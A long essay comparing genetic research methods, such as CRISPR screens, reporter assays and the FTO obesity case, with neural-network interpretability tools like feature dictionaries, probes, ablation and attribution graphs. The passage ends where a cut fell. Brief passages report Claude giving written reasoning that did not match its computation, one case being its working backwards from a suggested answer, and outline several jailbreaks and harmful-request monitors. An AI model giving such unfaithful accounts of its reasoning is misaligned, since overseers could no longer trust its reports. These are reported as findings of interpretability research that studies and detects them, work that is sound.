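Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's causal relevance, meaning that changing it changes the network's behaviour, from its causal role, meaning the operation it performs. Showing that a part is causally relevant doesn't establish its role, because several accounts of the operation may fit the same effect. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend deriving a prediction from each account and testing where the predictions differ.

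### Ho's measure and Google DeepMind's tests

Ho proposed increasing, step by step, the share of a network's activity that researchers can reconstruct. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the Google DeepMind team had decided to do less of this work, partly because a simpler method had beaten sparse autoencoders on a practical task.

Researchers compared two ways of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get round a model's refusals. One was a detector built from a few clear concepts. The other, simpler method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations fit to labelled examples. The researchers trained both on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on new kinds of prompt with different jailbreaks. They had expected the concept-based detector to cope better with the change.

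Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the linear probe ranked the harmful one higher more than 99.9 percent of the time, even on new kinds of prompts. No single feature from the dictionary could do this. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Retraining the dictionary on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also fitted linear probes to the reconstructed activations. On familiar kinds of prompt, these scored only about 0.2 percentage points lower than probes fitted to the original activations. On new kinds, they scored 4.8 points lower, ranking roughly one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with at most about one in 1,000 for the original probes. The dictionary had discarded information that mattered mainly in unfamiliar situations, which are the ones a safety monitor most needs to handle.

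Smith and colleagues concluded that researchers should spend much less effort improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more effort finding out why the features fail on real tasks. Kantamneni and Engels similarly warned in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for usefulness.

Smith's team also describes a hypothetical dictionary that would score well but be useless. A dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 entries could use 4,608 of them to copy the 2,304 activations, with one entry for positive values of each and one for negative values, and use the other 69,120 to detect particular two-word phrases. It would reconstruct the activations perfectly, and 94 percent of its entries would have clear labels, but those labelled entries would explain nothing. The sparsity penalty discourages this, but the example shows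 why the team prefers to weight frequently active features more heavily when averaging interpretability scores.

The practical test is also limited because "harmful intent" may be a loose human category that doesn't match any short list of the model's concepts. If so, even a perfect dictionary could do worse than a linear probe. In the comments on the post, one researcher argued on similar grounds that the result is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than the team supposed. Smith and colleagues also mention an Anthropic study in which sparse autoencoders were slightly better at detecting misuse related to biology.

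The dictionary did help the team find a flaw in the training data, a use they hadn't planned to test. Its entry for question marks separated the two sets of training prompts, because only the harmless ones included questions. The researchers removed this accidental clue, which improved the data for both methods. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could spot such flaws about as well.

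Geneticists have found ENCODE's maps more useful than neural network researchers have found feature dictionaries, partly because geneticists have no easy alternative for interpreting variants outside genes. A researcher who wants to know whether a network represents harmful intent can collect labelled examples and fit a probe directly. A feature dictionary should be most useful when nobody knows what to look for, and a test that starts from a named concept is a poor measure of that usefulness.

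### Parts that respond together

Geneticists can also guess what a gene does by seeing which other genes are active at the same times. They expose cells to many conditions, measure the activity of every gene in each, and group the genes whose activity rises and falls together into gene modules. If most of the genes with known functions in a module help repair DNA, a gene with an unknown function in that module probably does too.

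In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to a language model with only 3 million parameters. Its main parts are 16 attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. Instead of gene activity under different conditions, the researchers measured how each head affects the prediction of the token that came next in different pieces of text. They made small random changes to a head's weights and checked whether the changes that made the model worse overall also made this token less probable. If so, the head probably supports the prediction. If those changes made the token more probable, the head probably works against it.

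Each token in its context then had 16 numbers, and the researchers drew a map that placed tokens with similar numbers close together. Tokens that begin words, end words or repeat an earlier phrase moved into different regions during training. Spaces and line breaks formed a separate cluster that nobody had predicted. The researchers called it the spacing fin and linked it to counting spaces. Much the same map appeared in four copies of the model trained from different random starts.

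That reproducibility is encouraging, given how little the two Llama dictionaries had in common. But the model is thousands of times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, and spaces matter in it partly because of how its designers chose to split up text. As in genetics, parts that respond together may share a cause without doing the same job, so the groups are hypotheses to test by experiment.

### Pruning and junk DNA

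Researchers can also test how much of a network is necessary by deleting weights and measuring the effect, which is called pruning. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues cut AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without loss of accuracy. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh removed up to 60 percent of the weights from language models with about 175 billion weights each, and the models predicted text almost as well as before.

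These figures show that a smaller network can do nearly the same job, but not that the deleted weights were doing nothing, so they don't measure how much of a network is junk. Suppose two units always have the same activation $u$, and a later unit computes $0.5u + 0.5u$. A researcher can delete either weight and double the other without changing the output, even though both weights contributed to it. Han retrained the remaining weights after deleting the others, and Frantar and Alistarh adjusted theirs, so in both methods the remaining weights could compensate for the deleted ones. Hu and colleagues also cite experiments in which, without any such adjustment, later parts of a network partly made up for attention heads that researchers had switched off.

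Pruning results also depend on the inputs tested. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues at Google found that pruning image classifiers barely changed their overall accuracy but made them much worse on a small set of images, many of them unusual. A weight may be needed only for inputs that are rare or missing from the test, just as a stretch of DNA may matter only in situations that laboratory mice never encounter.

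The number of weights that can be removed from a network is a poor guide to how important the remaining ones are. Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that deleting one particular weight from a 7-billion-weight Llama model left it unable to produce sensible text, whereas deleting thousands of other unusually large weights did little harm.

Much junk DNA comes from transposable elements, which copy themselves in a way that weights can't. The number of weights is fixed before training begins, and gradient descent adjusts each one according to its effect on the error. Some may have had so little effect that they stayed close to their random starting values, and these would be the closest equivalent to junk DNA. To identify one, a researcher would have to try many values for it while keeping every other weight fixed, and find no difference in the network's output on any input that matters.

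## Experiments that alter genes in cells and organisms

Geneticists can go beyond mapping activity by deliberately changing a stretch of DNA, which is called a perturbation, and seeing what else changes. If a protein attaches to a site without affecting anything, deleting the site will make no difference. But a deletion can also seem harmless because another gene compensates, and even a deletion with an obvious effect often doesn't show what the missing part did.

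### Disabling genes

A knockout is a cell or organism in which researchers have completely disabled a gene. Most laboratories now make knockouts with CRISPR. They put an enzyme called Cas9 into a cell along with a short guide RNA, which has 20 letters that match the target gene. Cas9 cuts the DNA where the guide matches. The cell rejoins the ends but often adds or loses a few letters. Because cells read protein-coding DNA in groups of three letters, adding or losing one or two shifts every group after the cut, and the resulting protein usually doesn't work.

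A particular sequence of 20 letters should occur by chance in a genome the size of ours only about

$$\frac{2\times 3.1\times10^{9}}{4^{20}}\approx 0.006$$

times, so a guide usually has a single exact target. Cas9 sometimes tolerates mismatches, however. There are 32,551 sequences that differ from a given guide in at most three letters, which raises the expected number of chance matches to about 180. Cas9 also needs two Gs beside its target, and this lowers the number to about 11. Researchers therefore use several guides for each gene and are suspicious of an effect that only one of them produces.

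In a CRISPR screen, researchers make guide RNAs against every gene and add them to millions of cells, so that most of the altered cells receive one guide each. After two or three weeks, they count the guides that remain. If the guides against a gene have become rare, the cells without that gene must have died or grown slowly. In a typical human cell line, about 2,000 of the 20,000 protein-coding genes are essential in this sense.

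A screen shows which genes matter for growth in a dish, which is the second level of knowledge, but it reveals little about the third, what each gene does. For example, a cell dies if it can't copy its DNA or can't maintain its membrane, and the guide counts look the same in both cases.

### Testing thousands of regulatory sequences at once

Most variants that association studies find are outside protein-coding DNA, where a knockout is a crude test. A massively parallel reporter assay measures their effects more directly. *Cell type and condition specific functional annotation*, a study of variants linked to schizophrenia, describes the usual procedure. Researchers synthesise thousands of short pieces of DNA, each in two versions that differ by a single letter. They attach every piece to a reporter gene carrying a barcode, a short sequence that identifies the piece, and put the collection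 into cells. A piece that acts as a strong enhancer makes the cells produce many RNA copies of its barcode.

Suppose the two versions have a T and a C. If $R$ is the number of RNA copies of a version's barcodes and $D$ is the number of DNA copies that entered the cells, the effect of the variant is

$$\log_2\frac{R_C}{D_C}-\log_2\frac{R_T}{D_T}$$

If the C version yields 300 RNA copies and the T version 200, each from 100 DNA copies, the effect is $\log_2 1.5 \approx 0.58$.

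An early experiment described in *Editing GWAS* tested 32,373 variants and found 842 with an effect. In *Functional dissection of complex trait variants at single-nucleotide resolution* (2026), Layla Siraj, Ryan Tewhey and colleagues tested 221,412 variants in five types of cell. Statistical analysis had marked these variants as possible causes of differences in a trait, and 13,121 of them, about 6 percent, altered the activity of the reporter gene. Damage to a known protein binding site could plausibly explain only 69 percent of these effects. The team then changed the letters surrounding 136 variants one at a time. Among these 136, they could identify a responsible protein for 91 percent of the variants with no obvious explanation. In 11 percent of the pairs of nearby regulatory variants they tested, the effect of one variant depended on the other.

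According to the study's press release, EIN Presswire's *Scientists sharpen genetic maps to help pinpoint DNA changes*, the team resolved about 20 percent of the regions they tested, meaning that they found a DNA letter that probably matters in each. The assay does not identify the gene that this letter affects in a living cell, because a reporter gene takes that gene's place.

It can also miss real effects, as the standard enhancer test does at the BCL11A site near the fetal haemoglobin genes. *Massively parallel reporter assays for CYP3A4 enhancer variants alongside their native promoter* (Guttman, Krupkin and Ahituv, 2026) notes that most assays use short fragments and a minimal promoter, which loses much of the normal interaction between an enhancer and its gene. The researchers kept the real promoter when they tested 1,214 variants around CYP3A4, a gene that affects how people break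 down many drugs. Most of the variants still had little or no effect.

### The FTO variants and obesity

Geneticists have spent longer studying the FTO region's association with obesity than almost any other association with a common trait. In 2007 Timothy Frayling and colleagues found that adults with two copies of the region's risk version, who make up one in six adults, weighed about 3 kg more than those with none. The region is still the strongest common genetic influence on obesity, although it explains only about 0.3 percent of the variance in body mass index.

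The region contains 89 variants that people usually inherit together, so an association study can't separate their effects. All are in the first two introns of the gene FTO ("fat mass and obesity associated"). Since none seemed to damage the protein, researchers guessed that they altered how much of the protein cells make.

Experiments on mice appeared to confirm this. *FTO Obesity Risk Variants Are Linked to Adipocyte IRX3 Expression and BMI* reports that fasting lowered the activity of Fto, the mouse version of the gene, in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that controls appetite. It also reports that changing Fto activity there affected how much the mice ate. Mice with less Fto activity had less fat, even when they ate at least as much as other mice.

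These experiments were good evidence that FTO affects body weight, but not that the human variants act through FTO. In 2008 Danielle Reed and colleagues found that 31 percent of the knockout mouse strains that survived weighed less than normal mice, so a researcher who picked the wrong gene would still have had a fair chance of seeing the expected result.

In 2014 Scott Smemo, Marcelo Nóbrega and colleagues found that the DNA in FTO's introns makes physical contact with the promoter of IRX3, a gene about half a million letters away. In human brain samples, the variants were associated with differences in the activity of IRX3 but not FTO. Mice without Irx3 were 25 to 30 percent lighter than normal, though Reed's result is a reason to be cautious about this finding too.

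Melina Claussnitzer, Manolis Kellis and colleagues proposed a complete mechanism in 2015. They first compared the region with activity maps of 127 types of cell and tissue. According to *Systematic assays and resources for the functional annotation of non-coding variants*, this led them to a probable enhancer, 12,800 letters long, that was active in fat cells and seemed to matter most in their precursors. A precursor can become a white fat cell, which stores fat, or a beige one, which burns it to make heat. In people with the risk version, the precursors had higher activity of IRX3 and of IRX5, a related gene more than a million letters away.

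The team then narrowed the 89 variants to one, rs1421085, where some people have a C in place of a T. The C prevents a protein called ARID5B from attaching there and reducing the activity of IRX3 and IRX5, so both genes become more active and more of the precursors turn into white fat cells.

Finally, the researchers used CRISPR to change the C back to a T in cells from a person with the risk version. IRX3 and IRX5 became less active, and the cells' heat production rose about sevenfold. This edit is the best evidence in this case because it changed one letter and left the other 88 variants alone. It gave the researchers the fourth level of knowledge, what a given change will do, for one letter in one kind of cell. Laber and Cox (2015), in *FTO obesity variant circuitry and adipocyte browning in humans*, welcomed the work as a strategy for studying other associations outside protein-coding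 DNA.

Later experiments have raised doubts about several of these steps. *IRX3 Promotes the Browning of White Adipocytes* reported in 2017 that IRX3 pushes fat cells towards burning fat, the reverse of the 2015 account. It also notes that one earlier study had affected body weight by disrupting Irx3 in the hypothalamus and another by disrupting it in fat, so the relevant tissue was also uncertain. In 2021 Débora Sobreira, Nóbrega and colleagues found that several variants in the region alter enhancers in both brain and fat, and concluded that no single letter accounts for the whole effect.

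Two studies from 2023 found opposite effects of rs1421085 on heat production. *Human abdominal subcutaneous-derived active beige adipocytes carrying FTO rs1421085 obesity-risk alleles* found that human beige fat cells with the risk letter produced less heat, as Claussnitzer's team would have predicted. But when Zhang and colleagues gave mice the equivalent letter, their brown fat produced more heat and they gained less fat on a rich diet. The gene that became more active in those mice was Fto.

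The two results may differ because mice rely much more than people do on burning fat to keep warm. The evidence from human cells still favors IRX3 and IRX5, but a sevenfold change in the heat from cultured cells doesn't establish that these genes cause a 3 kg difference in weight. People with the risk letter also tend to eat more, which a mechanism confined to fat cells doesn't easily explain.

### How many associations have a demonstrated mechanism

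The most recent careful count comes from Alsheikh, Wollenhaupt and colleagues (2022), in *The landscape of GWAS validation*. They searched the literature up to February 2021 for variants outside protein-coding DNA that somebody had tested in a laboratory and that matched a known association with a disease. From 36,676 articles they ended up with 309 variants, which act on 252 genes in 130 diseases and related traits. Geneticists had by then linked more than 200,000 variants to traits, so the share with a tested mechanism was about

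$$\frac{309}{200{,}000}\approx 0.15\ \text{percent}$$

This fraction understates what geneticists know, because many of the 200,000 variants mark the same region of the genome and the review left out variants that alter proteins, whose effects are easier to trace. But a variant could enter the list with evidence of a molecular effect alone. Only about a third of the studies edited the genome, and a similar share used living animals. The FTO work did both, along with other experiments, and researchers still disagree about it.

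The 309 variants are also an unrepresentative sample. Only 7 percent are more than 100,000 letters from the nearest protein-coding gene, compared with 16 percent of the variants that association studies report. Alsheikh and colleagues suggest that researchers concentrate on variants close to the reported one, because most validated variants were found there. But researchers tend to test the closest candidates first, so most successes would be there in any case. *Enhancing the Promise of Drug Repositioning through Genetics* mentions estimates that a variant may act on the nearest gene only a third of the time.

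Researchers often look for the right gene by checking whether the variants linked to a trait are also associated with differences in a gene's activity. According to *Expanded Chromatin Accessibility Mapping Explains Genetic Variation Associated with Complex Traits*, this method produces a candidate for about 40 to 60 percent of regions. In September 2026, *Functional Annotation of Alzheimer’s Disease-Associated SNPs Based on Three-Dimensional Chromatin Structure* still described the mechanisms of the vast majority of regions as unknown.

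### Unexplained genes in a minimal cell

Biologists do not fully understand even the simplest genome they have built. In 2016 Clyde Hutchison, Craig Venter and colleagues announced JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with only the genes it needs to grow at a reasonable rate in a rich broth. They started with a synthetic, 901-gene version of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats. To find genes they could remove, they inserted pieces of DNA at random into the genomes of many cells. If a cell kept growing with an insertion in the middle of a gene, it could do without that gene.

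The team's first designs produced no living cells. Cells can survive without some genes but grow poorly, and removing several of these genes at once was fatal. In other cases a cell could lose either of two genes but not both. After restoring genes of both kinds, the team synthesised a genome with 473 genes and put it into a cell of a related species, where it replaced that cell's own genome. The new cells divided about every three hours, compared with every hour for the natural bacterium.

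Hutchison's team could not assign a specific function to 149 of the 473 genes. They had a general idea of what 84 of these did, such as the type of chemical reaction involved, but no idea what the other 65 or so did. The team could write any sequence into this genome, much as an engineer can write any number into a weights file, and this let them find a working set of genes without knowing the specific function of nearly a third of them.

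Later work has reduced the number of genes with unknown functions. A computer model of a slightly larger strain, JCVI-syn3A, left 30 essential genes without a known function, according to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*. In *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 15 percent of the original strain's 438 protein-coding genes have unknown functions. They compared the sequences and predicted shapes of 56 proteins that earlier researchers had left unexplained with those of known proteins. They found likely relatives for 16 of the 56, which leaves 40 without any.

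A gene's resemblance to a known gene only hints at its function. Several of the 16 resemble enzymes but lack the parts that make those enzymes work. Others resemble toxins or antitoxins, which many bacteria produce in pairs. Deleting an antitoxin gene can kill a cell by leaving the toxin unrestrained, so the gene looks essential even though the cell would be fine without both. The minimal cell's designers had already removed one toxin gene but kept its matching antitoxin gene, and disrupting the antitoxin gene still slows growth. Mushegian and colleagues suggest that its protein may have a second function. An insertion can also disturb neighbouring genes, so some genes may be listed as essential only because of the genes next to them.

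### Neglected human genes

*The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?* reports that about 10 percent of human protein-coding genes (some 2,000) have no function that anyone has shown experimentally or inferred from a similar gene. Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023) tried to measure and reduce this ignorance in *Functional unknomics*. They sorted human proteins and their relatives in other species into 7,515 families and gave each family a "knownness" score, based on how many functions a shared database lists for its best-known member and how reliable the evidence is. The share of families scoring 2 or less fell from 43 percent to 23 percent in ten years.

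Rocha and colleagues then tested little-known genes that humans share with fruit flies. They used RNA interference, which destroys a gene's RNA copies and so reduces its activity without altering the gene. At first, 162 of 358 genes seemed necessary for flies to reach adulthood. But other researchers had discovered that in some of these fly strains the inserted DNA was itself harmful because of its position in the genome. After the team removed those strains, 62 of the remaining 260 genes, or 24 percent, still appeared essential. Some of the other 198 affected fertility, movement or resistance to stress.

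A quarter of a group of genes that almost nobody had studied were needed to keep a fly alive, even though researchers had searched for such genes for decades. Researchers have mostly studied other genes, and the families that were best known in 2010 received the most new publications in the following years. Elie Dolgin reported in *Nature* in 2017 that just 100 human genes accounted for more than a quarter of the papers that the US National Library of Medicine had tagged with a gene.

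Rocha and colleagues list several reasons for this. Funders prefer genes with some evidence of importance, few laboratory tools exist for the others, and some genes may matter only under conditions that laboratories don't reproduce. The number of unexplained genes is a poor measure of how hard genomes are to understand, because nobody has seriously tried to explain many of them.

### Why knockouts mislead

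One gene can often compensate for the loss of another. Mice lacking both Irx3 and Irx5 have more severe defects than mice lacking either one, according to *Irx3 and Irx5*, so removing Irx3 alone gives too low an estimate of what it does.

Biologists have measured how common such relationships are in baker's yeast, which has about 6,000 genes. A yeast cell in rich broth can survive the loss of any one of about 5,000 of them. To test pairs, researchers compare how fast the double knockout grows with what they would expect if the two losses were unrelated. If $f_a$ and $f_b$ are the growth rates of the single knockouts relative to normal yeast and $f_{ab}$ is that of the double, the interaction is

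$$\varepsilon = f_{ab}-f_a f_b$$

Suppose one deletion reduces growth to 0.9 and another reduces it to 0.8. The double knockout should then grow at 0.72. If it grows at only 0.30, $\varepsilon$ is −0.42, and the two genes probably back each other up or support the same process. A positive value means the second loss did less harm than expected, perhaps because the first had already stopped a process that needs both genes.

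By 2016 Michael Costanzo, Charles Boone and colleagues had made more than 23 million double mutants. They found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, so roughly one double mutant in 25 grew differently than expected from the single mutants. The results also helped identify what genes do, because genes with similar sets of interactions tend to work on the same process.

The same project would be much larger in humans. The number of pairs among 20,000 genes is

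$$\frac{20{,}000\times19{,}999}{2}\approx 200\ \text{million}$$

compared with 18 million in yeast, and there are about 1.3 trillion sets of three. Yeast has one main type of cell, while a human has hundreds at least, and the interactions may differ among them. These figures don't contradict the finding that genetic effects on height mostly add up across a population. Common variants usually alter a gene's activity slightly, whereas a knockout removes it altogether, and backup may matter only after such a large loss.

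Cells can also compensate for a damaged gene. In 2015 Andrea Rossi, Didier Stainier and colleagues compared two ways of disabling egfl7, a gene involved in building blood vessels, in zebrafish. Blocking the gene's RNA caused severe defects, but most fish with a mutation in the gene itself were nearly normal because related genes had become more active. Stainier's group later traced this response to the faulty RNA that many mutated genes still produce. When they deleted enough of a gene that it made no RNA, related genes did not become more active, and the defects could be worse. A milder mutation can therefore hide a gene's importance more than a complete deletion does. Neural networks also partly compensate for damage, though by a different mechanism.

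The results also depend on the choice of cell. Rocha and colleagues cite an estimate that only 17 percent of the genes a fly needs are also essential in a widely used line of fly cells. A cell in a dish doesn't have to build a wing, find food or fight an infection, so a screen in cells will miss most of the genes whose loss would kill the animal. The right cell type is also often unknown, as in the FTO case, where researchers dispute whether to look in brain or fat.

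### The large experiments of 2025 and 2026

ENCODE's successor, the Impact of Genomic Variation on Function (IGVF) Consortium, publishes its experimental results and predictions together in an open catalogue, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe. Part of the consortium's work concerns "variants of uncertain significance", changes that doctors find in a patient's gene without knowing whether they are harmful.

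*A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* (February 2026) reports the consortium's results on protein-coding variants. It combines new experiments with earlier ones from other laboratories, for a total of more than a million measurements of 262,000 variants in 200 medically important genes. The experiments measure, for example, how much protein a cell makes, where in the cell the protein goes, and whether the cell grows. If about 1 percent of the genome is protein-coding, that DNA has some 93 million possible single-letter changes. The collection covers about 0.3 percent of them, concentrated in the genes where doctors most need answers.

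The method works especially well when a cell's survival depends on the gene. In January 2025, researchers reported testing almost 7,000 single-letter changes in an important part of BRCA2, a gene in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. They made each change in human cells that die without a working BRCA2 and recorded which changes disappeared from the dish. By combining these results with other evidence, they classified most of the changes as probably harmful or probably harmless. Doctors can use these classifications without knowing how each change affects the protein.

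Other groups have disabled nearly every gene and recorded much more than growth. In 2022 Joseph Replogle, Jonathan Weissman and colleagues used a version of CRISPR that silences genes without cutting them. For each of more than 2.5 million cells, they recorded which gene they had silenced and measured the activity of thousands of genes. Genes that work together should have similar effects when silenced. Silencing C7orf26, a gene then named only for its position on chromosome 7, had nearly the same effects as silencing the genes for several parts of a known molecular complex that processes RNA. Further experiments showed that its protein is another part of that complex. The researchers thus reached the third level for this gene without first guessing its function.

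Later experiments were larger. In June 2025 the company Xaira Therapeutics released data on 8 million cells from two human cell lines, covering nearly all protein-coding genes. In December a preprint from Alexander Marson, Jonathan Pritchard and colleagues described a similar experiment on 22 million immune cells taken directly from four human donors. They found that the effect of silencing a gene often depended on whether the cell was at rest or had been stimulated.

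That dependence makes the catalogue of needed experiments much longer. At 100 cells for each pair of genes, testing every pair once in one type of cell in one state would take

$$200\times10^{6}\times100 = 2\times10^{10}\ \text{cells}$$

which is about 900 times as many as in the immune cell experiment.

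## Experiments that alter parts of a neural network

Neural networks should have their greatest advantage over cells in experiments that intervene in them. A researcher can disable part of a network with a few lines of code that overwrite some of its activations during a run, and see the result in a fraction of a second, whereas a CRISPR screen takes weeks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, divides its methods into those that only observe a network and those that intervene in it. Feature dictionaries belong mostly to the first group.

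### Ablation and patching on one prompt

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

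Ablation can help decide between these. The researcher runs the prompt once and notes how strongly the model favours "Austin", then runs it again with some activations set to zero, such as those of the "Texas" features, and compares the two answers. Lindsey's team used a stronger version that pushes the features to a negative value. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. Features that promote naming a capital hardly changed. When the team suppressed those instead, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

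Blanking has a drawback. If an activation is never zero in ordinary use, the later layers receive an input unlike anything they met in training, and the answer may change for that reason alone. Activation patching avoids much of this by using values from another run. A researcher runs the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, saves the activations, and copies some of them into the Dallas run. Let $d$ be the model's score for "Sacramento" minus its score for "Austin". The effect of the patch is

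$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{Dallas}}}{d_{\text{Oakland}}-d_{\text{Dallas}}}$$

Suppose $d$ is −6 with Dallas and +6 with Oakland, and copying one layer's activations from the Oakland run into the Dallas run raises it to +3. The patch has moved $d$ 75 percent of the way to its Oakland value, so that layer probably carries most of the information about which state is meant. Lindsey's team did something similar with features. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features found in the Oakland run, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas would have no separate representation of the state to replace.

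These experiments are faster and more exact than a gene knockout. Cas9 sometimes cuts at the wrong place, whereas a researcher can overwrite exactly the activation they chose. They can restrict the change to one layer and one word, set it to any strength, and record everything the network computes afterward. The control is the same network run on the same prompt without the change. If a run takes a tenth of a second, one computer can do 12 million ablations in the two weeks that a CRISPR screen takes.

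Gradients make it cheaper still. If a part has activation $a$, removing it should change a score $d$ by about

$$a\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial a}$$

and a single backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every part at once. Like any gradient, it is unreliable for large changes, so researchers check the important cases by real ablation. They also have to choose their comparison carefully. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that patching results can vary with how researchers alter the prompt and how they measure the answer.

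### How an attribution graph is built

Ablation tests a part that researchers have already picked. They can use an attribution graph to find candidates without guessing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which has four main steps.

The first is to build a replacement for the parts of the network that are hard to read. Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a block of ordinary units that processes each word separately. Ameisen's team trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the output of those blocks using features that are mostly inactive. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Because the imitation is imperfect, the team added "error nodes" that make up the difference on the prompt being studied.

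Next, they freeze the attention patterns, which determine which words each head reads from, at the values they had in the original run. With these fixed, the input to any feature $t$ is a plain sum over earlier features $s$,

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Each term becomes an arrow in the graph. If "say Austin" receives 5 from "Texas", 3 from "say a capital", 1 from "Dallas" and 1 from an error node, then half of its input comes from Texas and a tenth is unexplained.

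Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the third step is to prune the ones with little influence on the answer. The usual settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes, and what is left explains about 20 percent less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes may remain, and researchers sort them by hand into groups with related meanings. For the Dallas prompt, the groups formed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combined with "capital" to promote "Austin". There was also a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model reasoned in two steps and used a shortcut at the same time.

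Finally, the researchers test the graph by intervening in the original model, because a graph of the replacement model could show a mechanism that the original doesn't have. Some of these tests are weaker than they look, since Lindsey's team held activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects before that layer match the direct effects in the graph. The team therefore considers changes in the model's final answer the most important check.

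### What Anthropic traced, and on how many prompts

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to about ten kinds of behaviour, including rhyme. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The same kind of change had no effect at any other position. The researchers had expected the model to select its rhymes only at the end of the line. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

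In another case, researchers asked the model for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and suggested an answer. The graph showed the model working backwards from the suggestion to an intermediate figure that would lead to it, although its written working looked like an ordinary calculation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in addition. Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit, but when asked to explain its method, it describes carrying the one, as taught in school.

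These cases are the successes, and Lindsey's team estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even there, the findings cover a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A trained researcher could see key mechanisms within ten minutes, but understanding the overall picture usually took one to two hours, plus time for follow-up experiments. Anthropic estimates that the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. That is much faster than the years geneticists have spent on FTO, but each graph explains only one token of output. At one or two hours per token, tracing a 1,000-token answer would take a researcher six months to a year of full-time work.

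The most serious omission was attention, which the method takes as given. For example, Claude chose B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph for that answer consisted mostly of features that respond to text following "(B)". It didn't show how Claude picked out 1945, because Claude did that by attending to the right option.

Freezing attention can reverse a result. In one jailbreak, a prompt hid a dangerous word in the first letters of other words, and Claude began to comply before refusing at the start of its next sentence. The researchers then set the features for "new sentence" to zero. Claude still refused, and more directly, when they froze attention, but it kept complying when they let attention respond to the change.

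The graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter. Claude has features for being unable to answer, which are on by default and which familiar names suppress. To explain why Claude answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that these features are off. Error nodes also leave gaps in the graphs. When a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace where the refusal came from.

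Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely the replacement resembles the original in a smaller, 18-layer model. Without any error correction, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. They had left out the easy prompts, so this understates the agreement on ordinary text. For pairs of features, the influence shown in a graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of real ablations. When they made the same change in both models, the results were similar one layer later but then diverged.

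### Tracing since March 2025

Other laboratories have repeated some of the work. In a joint review with researchers from Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma 2 2B also has a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, as well as a shortcut that skips Texas. They point out that a graph records only one run, so it can explain how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

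Anthropic began to fill the gap concerning attention within months. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds these interactions to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) applies a different tracing method to the same problem, looking for the reason each head attends where it does.

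Much of the other work from 2026 aims to save human time. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole procedure for Llama 3.1 8B. The program traces which parts contributed to an answer, groups the ones that respond to the same words and push towards the same outputs, and has a language model describe each group. To score a description, another model uses it to predict the group's behaviour, and the program calculates how well the predictions correlate with the actual behaviour. On questions like the Dallas one, the automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77 on average, against 0.78 for human ones. The automatic descriptions of a group's effect on the output scored 0.81, against 0.65 for human ones. However, a language model also did the scoring, which may favour descriptions written by a language model, and the Dallas circuit was already well understood.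 In a less familiar case, the program found groups of units behind a jailbreak that elicits harmful medical advice, and the researchers could steer the model with those groups.

ADAG works with the network's own units, without a dictionary of features. Earlier in 2026, Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of units were about as small as circuits made of features. If that holds for other tasks, researchers can trace computations without dictionaries, whose problems have taken up much of the field's effort, but they still need a way to interpret groups of units.

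*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also uses language models to label features. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies tracing to selected words in a model's written reasoning to detect cases like the cosine example, where the reasoning doesn't match the computation.

### Components that take over

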